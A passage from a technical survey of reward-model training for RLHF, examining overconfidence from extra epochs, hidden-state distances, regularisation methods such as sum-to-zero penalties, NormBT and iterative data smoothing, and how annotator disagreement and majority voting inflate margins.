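The evidence for reward models is less direct. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, describes training reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate analysis, training ran for five epochs and accuracy did not fall significantly. Accuracy would hold steady whether the extra training rescaled all rewards by a common factor or was harmless, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

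### One epoch in recent recipes

Training for one epoch is still common. *RLBFF* (2025) follows this practice, and *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) trained every reward model in its experiments for a single epoch. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, including the Skywork reward models, and notes that developers of recent multi-epoch models rarely explain the choice.

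Malik and colleagues tested the rule directly. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would get 25%. They trained 120 Bradley–Terry models, varying the base model, the data, the number of epochs and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The Tulu data contain 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data contain 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. The table gives average benchmark scores.

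| Base model | Data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

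A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. Another pair of models shared a base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs but scored 60.0 and 59.1, so differences of about a point may be chance. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points on the Tulu data look real, but the Qwen model's gain of 0.3 does not. In eight of the 18 combinations of base model and data, the best model had trained for two epochs.

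The number of epochs is also a poor measure of how much a model has trained. Two epochs at the lowest learning rate gave almost the same score as one epoch at three times that rate. One epoch at the highest rate did worse than either.

These results show that a second epoch can improve the order of the scores, but they don't measure calibration. Multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change accuracy. It also would not change the result on the sixth domain, Ties, which uses questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Ties tests whether correct answers score above incorrect ones, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model could therefore gain 3.5 points in its second epoch while becoming badly overconfident.

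Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and concluded that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently harm the resulting policy. At the highest learning rate, going from one epoch to three lowered the benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8 and the best-of-16 result from 51.5 to 48.0, but the policy's average score on other tasks fell only from 60.7 to 60.2. However, they report the best checkpoint of each PPO run over a range of settings. If inflated scores pushed a policy too far from its starting point late in a run, choosing the best checkpoint would hide most of the harm.

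### Growing distances between hidden states

In the worked example, training increases the weights while the features stay fixed. A neural network can also increase its margins by changing the features. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied which happens in practice.

A reward model's last layer multiplies the final hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, by a vector of output weights $W$. The margin is then a product of three factors:

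$$m=W^{\top}(h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}})=\|W\|\cdot\|h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\|\cdot\cos\psi$$

The first factor is the norm (length) of the output weights, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. ψ is the angle between the output weights and the line joining the hidden states, so its cosine is large when the two responses' hidden states differ mainly in the direction of the output weights.

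The usual random initialisation gives $W$ a norm of about 1. Hong and colleagues found that the norm was still close to 1 after training, averaged over four runs for each model. But the distance between hidden states kept growing through training in both models for which they plot it, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.2 3B. The distances also became more spread out, with a longer tail of very distant pairs.

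They explain the stable norm by the gradient on $W$, whose size for each pair is the error times the distance between the pair's two hidden states. The gradient stays small because the hidden states are close together early in training, when the errors are large, and most of the errors have shrunk by the time the hidden states are farther apart.

The growing tail means that some pairs must have moved apart by a larger factor than others, because if all distances had grown by the same factor, the distribution would have stretched without changing shape. But the measurements do not show which features of the responses separated those pairs, so they do not show whether length or lists gained weight relative to quality.

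It is also unclear whether the growth amounts to overconfidence. To control the experiment, Hong and colleagues took their labels from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that stood in for true human preference. ArmoRM labels a given pair the same way every time, so the labels contain none of the disagreement found among human judges. Very large margins would therefore be justified in a new model that could reproduce those labels perfectly. Their models matched ArmoRM's labels on only about 81% to 85% of new comparisons from the training prompts, so very large margins on all pairs would still be overconfident.

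### The sum-to-zero penalty

Hong and colleagues argue that the growing variation in the norms of hidden states is a main cause of what they call over-optimization. They use the word for a reward model that fits its training distribution better and better but stops improving on new prompts and responses. (The term more commonly refers to a later stage, in which training a policy against a reward model raises its score but lowers true quality.) Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

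$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\,\bar r^{\,2},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,\text{preferred}}+r_{i,\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Here B is the number of pairs in a batch, $\bar r$ is the average score in the batch, and λ, set to 0.001 in most of the experiments, controls the strength of the penalty.

The formula does not directly restrain extreme scores, which is its stated purpose. In a batch with a single pair, scores of +10 and −10 incur no penalty, even though their margin of 20 implies near-certainty, while scores of 11 and 10 incur a penalty of about 110 times λ with a margin of only 1.

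The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues give it as proportional to each response's own score, which would indeed shrink the largest scores most. Differentiating the penalty instead gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\bar r^{\,2}}{\partial r_{i,j}}=\frac{\bar r}{B}$$

for every response in the batch. The preferred and rejected responses get the same push in the same direction, so the margin between them gets none. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the square of the mean score plus 1/B times the variance of the pairs' midpoints. The midpoint of +10 and −10 is zero, and no margin appears anywhere in the expression.

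Hong and colleagues show that the norms of hidden states vary much less with the penalty than without it. Centring the scores on zero can even out the norms by itself, without changing the margins. Since $W$ has a norm of about 1, the score is roughly the hidden state's component along $W$. Suppose the rest of each hidden state has a length of 10. Scores of 10 and 0 then give norms of 14.1 and 10, while scores of 5 and −5 both give 11.2. The margin is 10 in each case.

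The penalty could still affect the margins indirectly, because the same network produces all the hidden states. Experiments would have to determine whether it helps.

For the main comparison, Hong and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models. They trained on one pair of responses for each of 51,200 prompts and tested the reward models in four conditions:

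- the same prompts, with the two responses left out of training
- new prompts, with responses from the same 17 language models
- the same prompts, with responses from four other language models
- new prompts, with responses from those four other models

They measured accuracy in the first condition and Kendall's τ in the others. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2 3B.

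| Training loss | Same prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New response models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| With sum-to-zero penalty | 84.9% | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Hinge loss | 84.6% | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Normalised scores | 81.6% | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Extra push on scores | 83.8% | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.585 |

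The penalty did best in this test. Its advantage was smaller for the Qwen2.5 1.5B model, where τ rose by less than 0.002 in each of the three conditions that used the penalty. Rescaling all the scores by a common factor would not change any of these measures, so the gains must come from a better ordering of the responses.

Results from the other losses are mixed on whether large margins are the problem. The last loss adds a term to the usual loss that rewards high scores for preferred responses and low scores for rejected ones. It did worse than the usual loss alone, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. The hinge loss, which stops increasing a margin once it reaches a set size, made little difference. The normalised loss divides each margin by the combined size of the two scores, so the input to the logistic function can never exceed 1.41. It limits scale most strictly, and it did worst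 in every condition.

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on Skywork data and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and style of the responses. The worse response has the more elaborate style in hard pairs, and the better response does in easy pairs. As λ increased from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 87.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. A drop in the relative weight of style would produce this pattern. The pattern is hard to explain by the penalty's direct effect, which shifts the rewards of both responses in a pair equally.

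In the final test, they used these models to train a policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared the outputs on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges answers and a statistical correction offsets its bias toward long ones.

| Policy | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Plain Bradley–Terry reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
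| Reward model with sum-to-zero penalty | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The 40% reduction in length that Hong and colleagues report is relative to the policy before reinforcement learning. The 7% gain in win rate is relative to the plain reward model and amounts to 0.6 percentage points. One weakness of the comparison is that the plain reward model was a checkpoint released by Skywork, not one that Hong and colleagues had trained with the same recipe. Both runs also used the same β of 0.05, so if the two reward models' scores differed in scale, the effective strength of the penalty differed too.

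In an independent test, Xie and colleagues found no benefit from adding the penalty to a small reward model based on Gemma 2B. The model scored 72.23 on the older RewardBench benchmark with the penalty and 72.25 without it.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

The distance between hidden states also determines how much a model learns from each pair. For the output weights, the size of the gradient is exactly

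$$\Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\Big\|=(1-\sigma(m))\,\|h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\|$$

and Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form for the whole network, on the assumption that it varies smoothly. Two pairs with the same error can therefore have very different effects on training. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal errors, the gradient still grew steadily with distance.

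Close pairs often differ in a small but decisive way. In one example, two programs meant to find the largest prime factor of a number n are identical except for one variable. The correct program tests whether each divisor is prime, and the faulty one tests n itself. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request lie much further apart. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

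A small calculation shows how this could affect relative weights. Suppose half the pairs differ only in length, and judges prefer the longer response 70% of the time. The other half differ only in correctness, and judges prefer the correct response 90% of the time. Suppose also that only the output layer's weights change during training, and that the two responses' hidden states are 1 unit apart in the length pairs and 0.2 units apart in the correctness pairs. For the same error, the output weight for correctness then changes 0.2 times as fast as the weight for length, and each unit of it adds only 0.2 to the margin, so the correctness margin grows 0.04 times as fast as the length margin.

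When the length margin reaches 0.80, close to its calibrated value of 0.85, the correctness margin is only 0.20, compared with a calibrated value of 2.20. The model therefore gives the correct response a 55% chance of winning when it should give 90%. The correctness margin takes 38 times as long to reach 2.0 as the length margin takes to reach 0.80.

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss on each pair by

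$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\|+\epsilon}$$

where μ is a running average of the distances and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the calculation above, the correctness margin would reach 0.78 instead of 0.20 by the time the length margin reached 0.80. This is a large improvement, though it still leaves the predicted probability at 68%.

Across two base models and two datasets, NormBT raised the average RewardBench score by 1.2 to 1.7 points and the reasoning score by 3.3 to 7.6 points. When Xie and colleagues repeated one comparison with five random seeds, the average gain was 1.5 points, with a reported error of 0.6. Without the running average, the Gemma model's score fell to 67.8, well below its score with the plain loss. In best-of-n selection, NormBT also picked responses that a larger reward model rated more highly.

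NormBT does not correct overconfidence. The distance between two responses is the same whichever one wins, so the extra factor gives equal weight to labels for and against a response, and the calibrated margin remains $\ln(q/(1-q))$. NormBT may even make the model memorise noise faster. Some close pairs are near-duplicates whose labels carry little information, and Xie and colleagues warn that their method could amplify noise in such data. They had removed pairs with identical ratings from their own training set. A later experiment with sixty reward models combines NormBT and the sum-to-zero penalty with soft labels.

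### Early stopping as a fix

Stopping after one epoch prevents a model from predicting a pair's label from memory, and Anthropic's calibration curves suggest that this can work for real reward models. The protection is weaker if the same response or a close copy recurs within the epoch, as happened in InstructGPT.

Training for one epoch is a crude substitute for stopping at the right time. That time depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and, as in the proof by Wu and colleagues, the true weights, so it need not coincide with the end of the first epoch. Malik and colleagues found gains in the second epoch, which suggests that one epoch was too short for their models at low learning rates, at least for ranking.

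A single stopping time also applies to every feature. Features that differ widely between responses, such as length and format, may reach their calibrated weights while subtle reasoning errors still have very little weight. Stopping then leaves the weights wrong relative to one another, which temperature scaling can't fix. Stopping early also doesn't remove the calibrated weight of a spurious feature, such as a list that tends to accompany correct answers.

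The overall scale of a reward model's scores is easier to correct after training than the relative weights of its features. A developer could therefore train past one epoch for as long as the held-out loss after temperature scaling keeps falling, then divide the scores by the best temperature. This would give the model more time to learn subtle features without keeping the inflated margins that come with longer training. It would still require held-out labels from the same kind of judges, on prompts and responses that do not appear in the training data.

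## A three-response example and iterative data smoothing

Iterative data smoothing, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, changes the labels during training, whereas early stopping limits how long a model trains on fixed labels. They first motivate the method with a three-response example in which one unlucky comparison ruins the maximum-likelihood fit.

### One comparison that goes the wrong way

Response 1 has a true score of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer response 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The reward model is a list of three scores. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but one comparison of responses 1 and 3.

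Response 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2, which puts its fitted margin over response 2 close to the calibrated value of 1. The single comparison between responses 1 and 3 can't include both wins and losses, so nothing keeps that margin finite. Response 1 wins it with probability 0.73, and the loss then keeps falling as the score of response 3 goes to minus infinity. If response 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, maximum likelihood rates it infinitely better than response 1. The fit is overconfident in both cases, but it puts the wrong response first only when response 3 wins. The score of response 3 works like the private details in the earlier worked example, because it affects only one comparison.

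Zhu and colleagues formalize the example as a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the maximum-likelihood fit exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving response 3. The probability that exactly one such comparison occurs is about 0.37, and response 3 wins it with probability 0.27. More responses create more chances for an upset, so the probability of failure can come close to 1.

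A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response picks response 3 and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't help, because an infinite score outweighs the penalty at any finite β.

In the paper's introduction, Zhu and colleagues say the root cause of overfitting and overoptimization is that the usual loss is unsuitable for such unevenly covered data. In the conference abstract, they refer more cautiously to "potential reasons".

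### How long the damage takes

Scores would become infinite only if training never ended. Suppose that, in each pass over the data, every comparison moves the scores of its two responses by 0.001 times the model's error on that comparison. After about ten passes, the scores of responses 1, 2 and 3 are close to 0.5, −0.5 and 0. If response 3 won its only comparison, it overtakes response 1 after about 600 passes and leads by 5 points after about 100,000. A neural network can memorise a label much faster, but it is likely to learn in a similar order, with frequent patterns first and single labels later.

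The expected loss also rises very little at finite margins. Only about one comparison in 1,000 involves response 3, so a margin of 10 in the wrong direction adds 0.007 to the expected loss. A developer who watched only the held-out loss could easily miss an error that changes which response the policy learns to produce.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

One remedy is to lower the scores of responses that have few comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), an earlier paper by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, proves that policies based on maximum likelihood can fail where a pessimistic version comes close to the best possible performance. For a list of separate scores, the pessimistic version is

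$$\hat r_{\text{PE}}(a)=\hat r_{\text{ML}}(a)-\frac{\lambda_a}{\sqrt n},\qquad \lambda_a=\big\|\text{column } a \text{ of }(\mathcal{L}+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\big\|$$

The diagonal of the matrix $\mathcal{L}$ holds the share of comparisons that involve each response. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the share of comparisons between the two corresponding responses. The small constant ε makes the matrix invertible. Responses with few comparisons have a larger $\lambda_a$, so they lose more points.

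The guarantee requires that the best response appear in enough comparisons and that all scores stay within a fixed range. Without a fixed range, the method can't fix the three-response example, because response 3's penalty exceeds response 1's by at most a third of a point, while the gap between their scores is infinite. If scores have to lie between 0 and 1, response 1 needs a score near 1 to fit its record against response 2. Response 3 can then score only slightly higher than response 1, so its larger penalty can put response 1 first.

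A neural network's scores have no such limits, and its confidence intervals are hard to estimate and take a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues cite both problems as reasons for developing a different method.

### Wins minus losses after one gradient step

Their argument for early stopping relies on a theorem about one gradient descent step. If all responses start with equal scores, that step gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses, as in the InstructGPT rankings.

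In the example with an upset, the totals are +461 for response 1, −462 for response 2 and +1 for response 3. Response 1 comes first despite its loss to response 3. A response with few comparisons can't move far from zero in one step, so the step has an effect similar to pessimism. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason training for one or two epochs works well.

The same rule favours responses that appear often. One with 55 wins and 45 losses outranks one with five wins and no losses. The rule also applies to features in a linear reward model. Suppose length differs in 10,000 pairs and the longer response wins 70% of them, while correctness differs in another 100 pairs and the correct response wins 90%. Wins minus losses is 4,000 for length and 80 for correctness, so after one step length has 50 times the weight of correctness. With calibrated weights, correctness would have 2.6 times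 the weight of length. An epoch normally contains many steps, which reduces the distortion, but stopping too early still gives common features too much weight relative to rare ones.

### How data smoothing works

Iterative data smoothing gives each comparison i a label $y_i$, the target probability for the response that won. All labels start at 1, and training then repeats two updates. The model takes a gradient step on the usual loss, with the current labels as soft labels:

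$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L,\qquad L=-\frac1n\sum_i\big[y_i\ln\sigma(m_i)+(1-y_i)\ln\sigma(-m_i)\big]$$

Every label then moves part of the way towards the new model's prediction:

$$y_i\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,y_i+\gamma\,\sigma(m_i)$$

Here α is the learning rate and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the labels change. If γ is 0, this is the ordinary fit. The gradient of the loss with respect to a margin is now proportional to $y_i-\sigma(m_i)$ instead of $1-\sigma(m_i)$, so it is zero when the label equals the prediction.

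The table tracks the three-response example when the worse response wins the single comparison. As before, in each pass, each comparison moves the scores by 0.001 times its error, and γ is 0.1.

| Passes | Score of response 1 | Score of response 2 | Score of response 3 | Label where 1 beat 2 | Label where 3 beat 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
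| 2 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Response 1 now stays first however long training continues. Its margin over response 2 settles at 0.88, slightly below the calibrated value of 1. The label on the upset falls to 0.39, so the data now favour response 1 in a comparison it lost. The scores still aren't the true ones. Responses 2 and 3 are equally good, but response 3 ends up about 0.45 points higher because its score hardly changes during training.

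The method works because all labels move at the same rate, γ, while the margin between two responses' scores moves at a rate proportional to the number of times the pair was compared. If a pair has many comparisons, its margin gets close to the observed win rate before the labels have changed much, but if it has very few, the label reaches the model's prediction before the scores have moved much.

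Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for pairs with many comparisons. Let μ be the observed win rate, n the number of comparisons of the pair and T the training time. If γT is at most a small number δ, the squared error of the predicted probability is at most the larger of

$$2(1-e^{-\delta})\quad\text{and}\quad e^{-\mu(1-\mu)\alpha nT}$$

If δ is 0.01 and the pair has enough comparisons to make the exponential term negligible, the prediction is within 0.14 of the observed win rate. This guarantee is loose, and the error in the table is much smaller.

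### Whether training ends in a tie

The same theorem states that the method has only one fixed point, a tie with a margin of 0 and a label of 0.5. An appendix extends this to all pairs at once. If that were right, data smoothing would eventually erase everything the model had learned, and developers would have to stop it early, as they do with ordinary training.

However, the equations behind this result don't match the algorithm. They use one label for all comparisons of a pair, the target for whichever response won, and move it towards the probability that response 1 wins. When response 2 won, the label should instead move towards the predicted probability that response 2 wins. In the example, that probability is 0.29, but the equations move the label towards 0.71. The average target for response 1 then drops to about 0.60, the scores shrink to match, and the cycle repeats until the two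 responses are tied.

The algorithm itself gives each comparison its own label. Once all labels equal the model's predictions, both updates stop, whatever the scores are. For a linear reward model, a short calculation shows where this happens. Let $x_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. Each pair of updates changes the weights by α times the average of $x_i(y_i-\sigma(m_i))$ and each label by $-\gamma(y_i-\sigma(m_i))$. If the weights start at zero and the steps are small, adding up all the changes gives

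$$\theta=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i x_i(1-y_i)$$

At rest $y_i=\sigma(m_i)$, which turns this into the condition for a minimum of

$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2\alpha}\|\theta\|^2$$

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights at the minimum finite even when the data are separable. Training therefore doesn't have to stop at a particular time, but a developer has to choose γ/α instead, which also requires held-out data.

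Zhu and colleagues also tried a second version, which keeps the hard labels and multiplies the loss on each comparison by max(2c − 1, 0). The confidence c starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction in the same way as $y_i$. They prove that the true scores are a resting point of this version, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the original. If each comparison lists its winner first, this is probably because the confidence in comparisons that response 2 won falls below 0.5 once the model favours response 1, and their loss drops to zero. The remaining comparisons, all won by response 1, then push its margin up without limit.

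### Rare details and common features

The penalty form shows what data smoothing would do in the earlier worked example, where the longer response won 70% of 10,000 pairs. With γ/α set to 0.001, a private detail can add at most 0.1 to the margin of its pair, so the model memorises very little. The weight on length settles at 0.84, just below its calibrated value of 0.85. In ordinary training it had reached 2.43 and was still rising.

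Data smoothing can thus prevent inflation caused by memorisation, but it barely changes the calibrated weight of a common feature. If judges tend to favour longer answers for no good reason, the reward model will still learn this tendency as strongly as it appears in the labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting and overoptimization to the variance of human preference data and say that bias may also contribute. A widespread preference for length is such a bias, and softening the labels of rare comparisons doesn't remove it.

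The method can also make relative weights worse. Suppose the dataset has ten more pairs that differ only in correctness, and the correct response wins nine of them. The calibrated weight of correctness is 2.20, but data smoothing with the same γ/α leaves it at about 0.3, well below the weight of length. A cautious estimate is reasonable with only ten comparisons, but the resulting reward model prefers a longer incorrect answer to a shorter correct one.

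### Experiments with simulated and relabelled data

Zhu and colleagues first simulated their hard example with 10 and 20 responses and only 60 comparisons. During training, the loss rose under ordinary and pessimistic maximum likelihood, but under data smoothing it fell and then levelled off. They then computed the best policy for each set of scores at different penalty strengths. As the penalty weakened, data smoothing led to the best response, while the other two methods lost true reward. They suggest that the pessimistic version failed because the scores had no upper limit. They ran only one random seed, and the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled, so the simulation is more an illustration than a test.

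The neural network experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Zhu and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, already trained on this dataset, as the ground truth and used its scores to relabel the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs, while with data smoothing the test loss fell steadily until training converged.

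That curve is smooth partly because Zhu and colleagues restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch. They did this because bad labels in one epoch could damage the model. The validation loss at the end of an epoch therefore can't rise above its earlier best. They measured the reported loss on a separate test set, but a large validation set will usually give similar results. The ordinary fit's loss rose, which suggests that they didn't restore its checkpoints in the same way.

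The labels also moved quickly. With γ at 0.7, the original label makes up 30% of the target after one epoch, 9% after two and less than 3% after three, and the model's own predictions make up the rest. Later epochs therefore mostly train the model to reproduce what it has already learned, which is close to stopping early.

The policy results are stronger evidence that data smoothing helps beyond early stopping. For each method, Zhu and colleagues used the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO, so the ordinary fit also had the benefit of early stopping. Even so, its policy began to lose true reward after a few thousand steps, while the true reward under data smoothing continued to rise.

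This advantage could come from the scale of the scores, their order or both. All runs used the same weak penalty (β = 0.001), so larger score differences in the ordinary fit could explain the advantage. Zhu and colleagues did not report a test with a stronger penalty.

On the Anthropic data, the ordinary fit's test accuracy fell during training, so its errors went beyond a common rescaling of the rewards. On a second dataset, of summary comparisons, accuracy did not fall much and the two methods differed little in loss, but their policies differed clearly in true reward. Either a difference in scale or errors on responses that only the trained policy writes could produce this result. Neither experiment measured how much weight the reward models gave to length or any other feature.

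### Later work on rare comparisons

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that the three-response failure doesn't require infinite scores. The paper limits all true rewards and policy parameters to between 0 and 1 and studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With probability at least 0.099, DPO and several of its variants end up with a policy whose true reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. The failure again happens because a bad response wins one comparison against a better one.

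They also describe the opposite error. If a good response appears in only one comparison and loses it, training can make the policy worse than it was at the start. Their remedy, dynamic labels, moves each label towards the value at which its gradient would be zero. Their implementation uses the single observed label as the estimate of the judges' preference, which makes the label update the same as in data smoothing, with the margin computed from the policy's log-probabilities.

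Rashidinejad and Tian used the POWER method to train 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies with and without dynamic labels. They trained the "Base" policies on existing responses. For the "Instruct" policies, they started from a model that Meta had tuned to follow instructions and trained it on its own responses. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 models, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length.

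| Data and policy | AlpacaEval 2.0, fixed labels | AlpacaEval 2.0, dynamic labels | Arena-Hard, fixed labels | Arena-Hard, dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 29.6 | 31.5 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 43.5 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 46.9 | 49.0 | 38.0 | 41.5 |

Dynamic labels helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. The version with dynamic labels had one more setting to tune, which may account for some of the gain. The results support the label update as a way to train policies, but they don't replicate the reward-model experiments, because these policies learned directly from the preference comparisons.

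Choosing checkpoints by evaluation loss, as Zhu and colleagues did, may also discard better models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that higher evaluation loss went with better win rates in DPO training, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse policy. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so the result may not apply to reward models, but it is a reason to judge a reward model by the policy trained with it as well as by its loss.

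## Confident scores on comparisons that divide annotators

Iterative data smoothing uses the reward model's own predictions to estimate how uncertain a label is. A developer can also measure this uncertainty directly by asking several people to judge the same pair. Some projects do this but usually publish only one combined label per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgments behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested whether reward models are less confident about pairs that divide annotators.

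### What annotators disagree about

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, four annotators either called one response slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. For each pair, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of both responses from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

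A pair counts as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who train on it see less disagreement than the annotators expressed.

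Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the pairs that divided annotators to look for possible causes of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
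| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement between annotators, and reward models may overweight both. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but some may consistently want shorter ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste, and that treating it as noise is a mistake. Their method can't fully establish this, because reading two responses shows how they differ but not whether the same annotator would make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Someone who picks one response 80% of the time and the other 20% would match their earlier choice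 equally often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Some split votes may therefore come from people who are individually unsure.

The calibrated margin is the same whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because individuals choose inconsistently. Separate reward models for different users could help with the first problem but not the second.

### What majority voting does before training starts

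Developers commonly combine several judgments by majority vote. If three of five annotators prefer response A, the calibrated margin is only about 0.41, but the majority label records a certain win for A. The data therefore overstates the annotators' agreement before training begins.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if many similar pairs have the same underlying split. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would prefer A, and five of them, chosen at random, vote on each pair. A then wins the vote in 68% of pairs, and a model that fits these labels perfectly learns a margin of 0.77. The table gives the margins for other splits.

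| Share who prefer A | Calibrated margin | Margin learned from majorities of three | Margin learned from majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

Overfitting can increase the margins further, but the inflation in the table would remain even with unlimited data and ideal early stopping. If the held-out labels are also majority votes, the usual calibration check won't detect the inflation, because the model's probabilities match those labels. Temperature scaling on those labels wouldn't remove it either. A developer needs individual judgments in the held-out data to detect it.

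Majority voting multiplies different margins by different factors. With five annotators, the margin grows by a factor of 1.9 at a 60% split and 2.2 at a 90% split. In the earlier example of lists and correctness, which had these two splits, the ratio of the correctness weight to the list weight would rise from 5.4 to 6.2 if each pair differed in only one feature. So majority voting makes the model overconfident but slightly reduces the list's relative weight, as slow memorisation did in the worked example.

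When only the ranking matters, a good argument for majority labels is that a vote among five people identifies the more popular response more reliably than one person's choice. The resulting probability is also correct if it means the chance that a panel of five would choose A, but it is overconfident if a developer reads it as the chance that a single user would choose A.

Labels from an AI judge can hide disagreement in the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a language model with a standard judging prompt. The model picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they disagreed.

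### Confidence on agreed, tied and divided pairs

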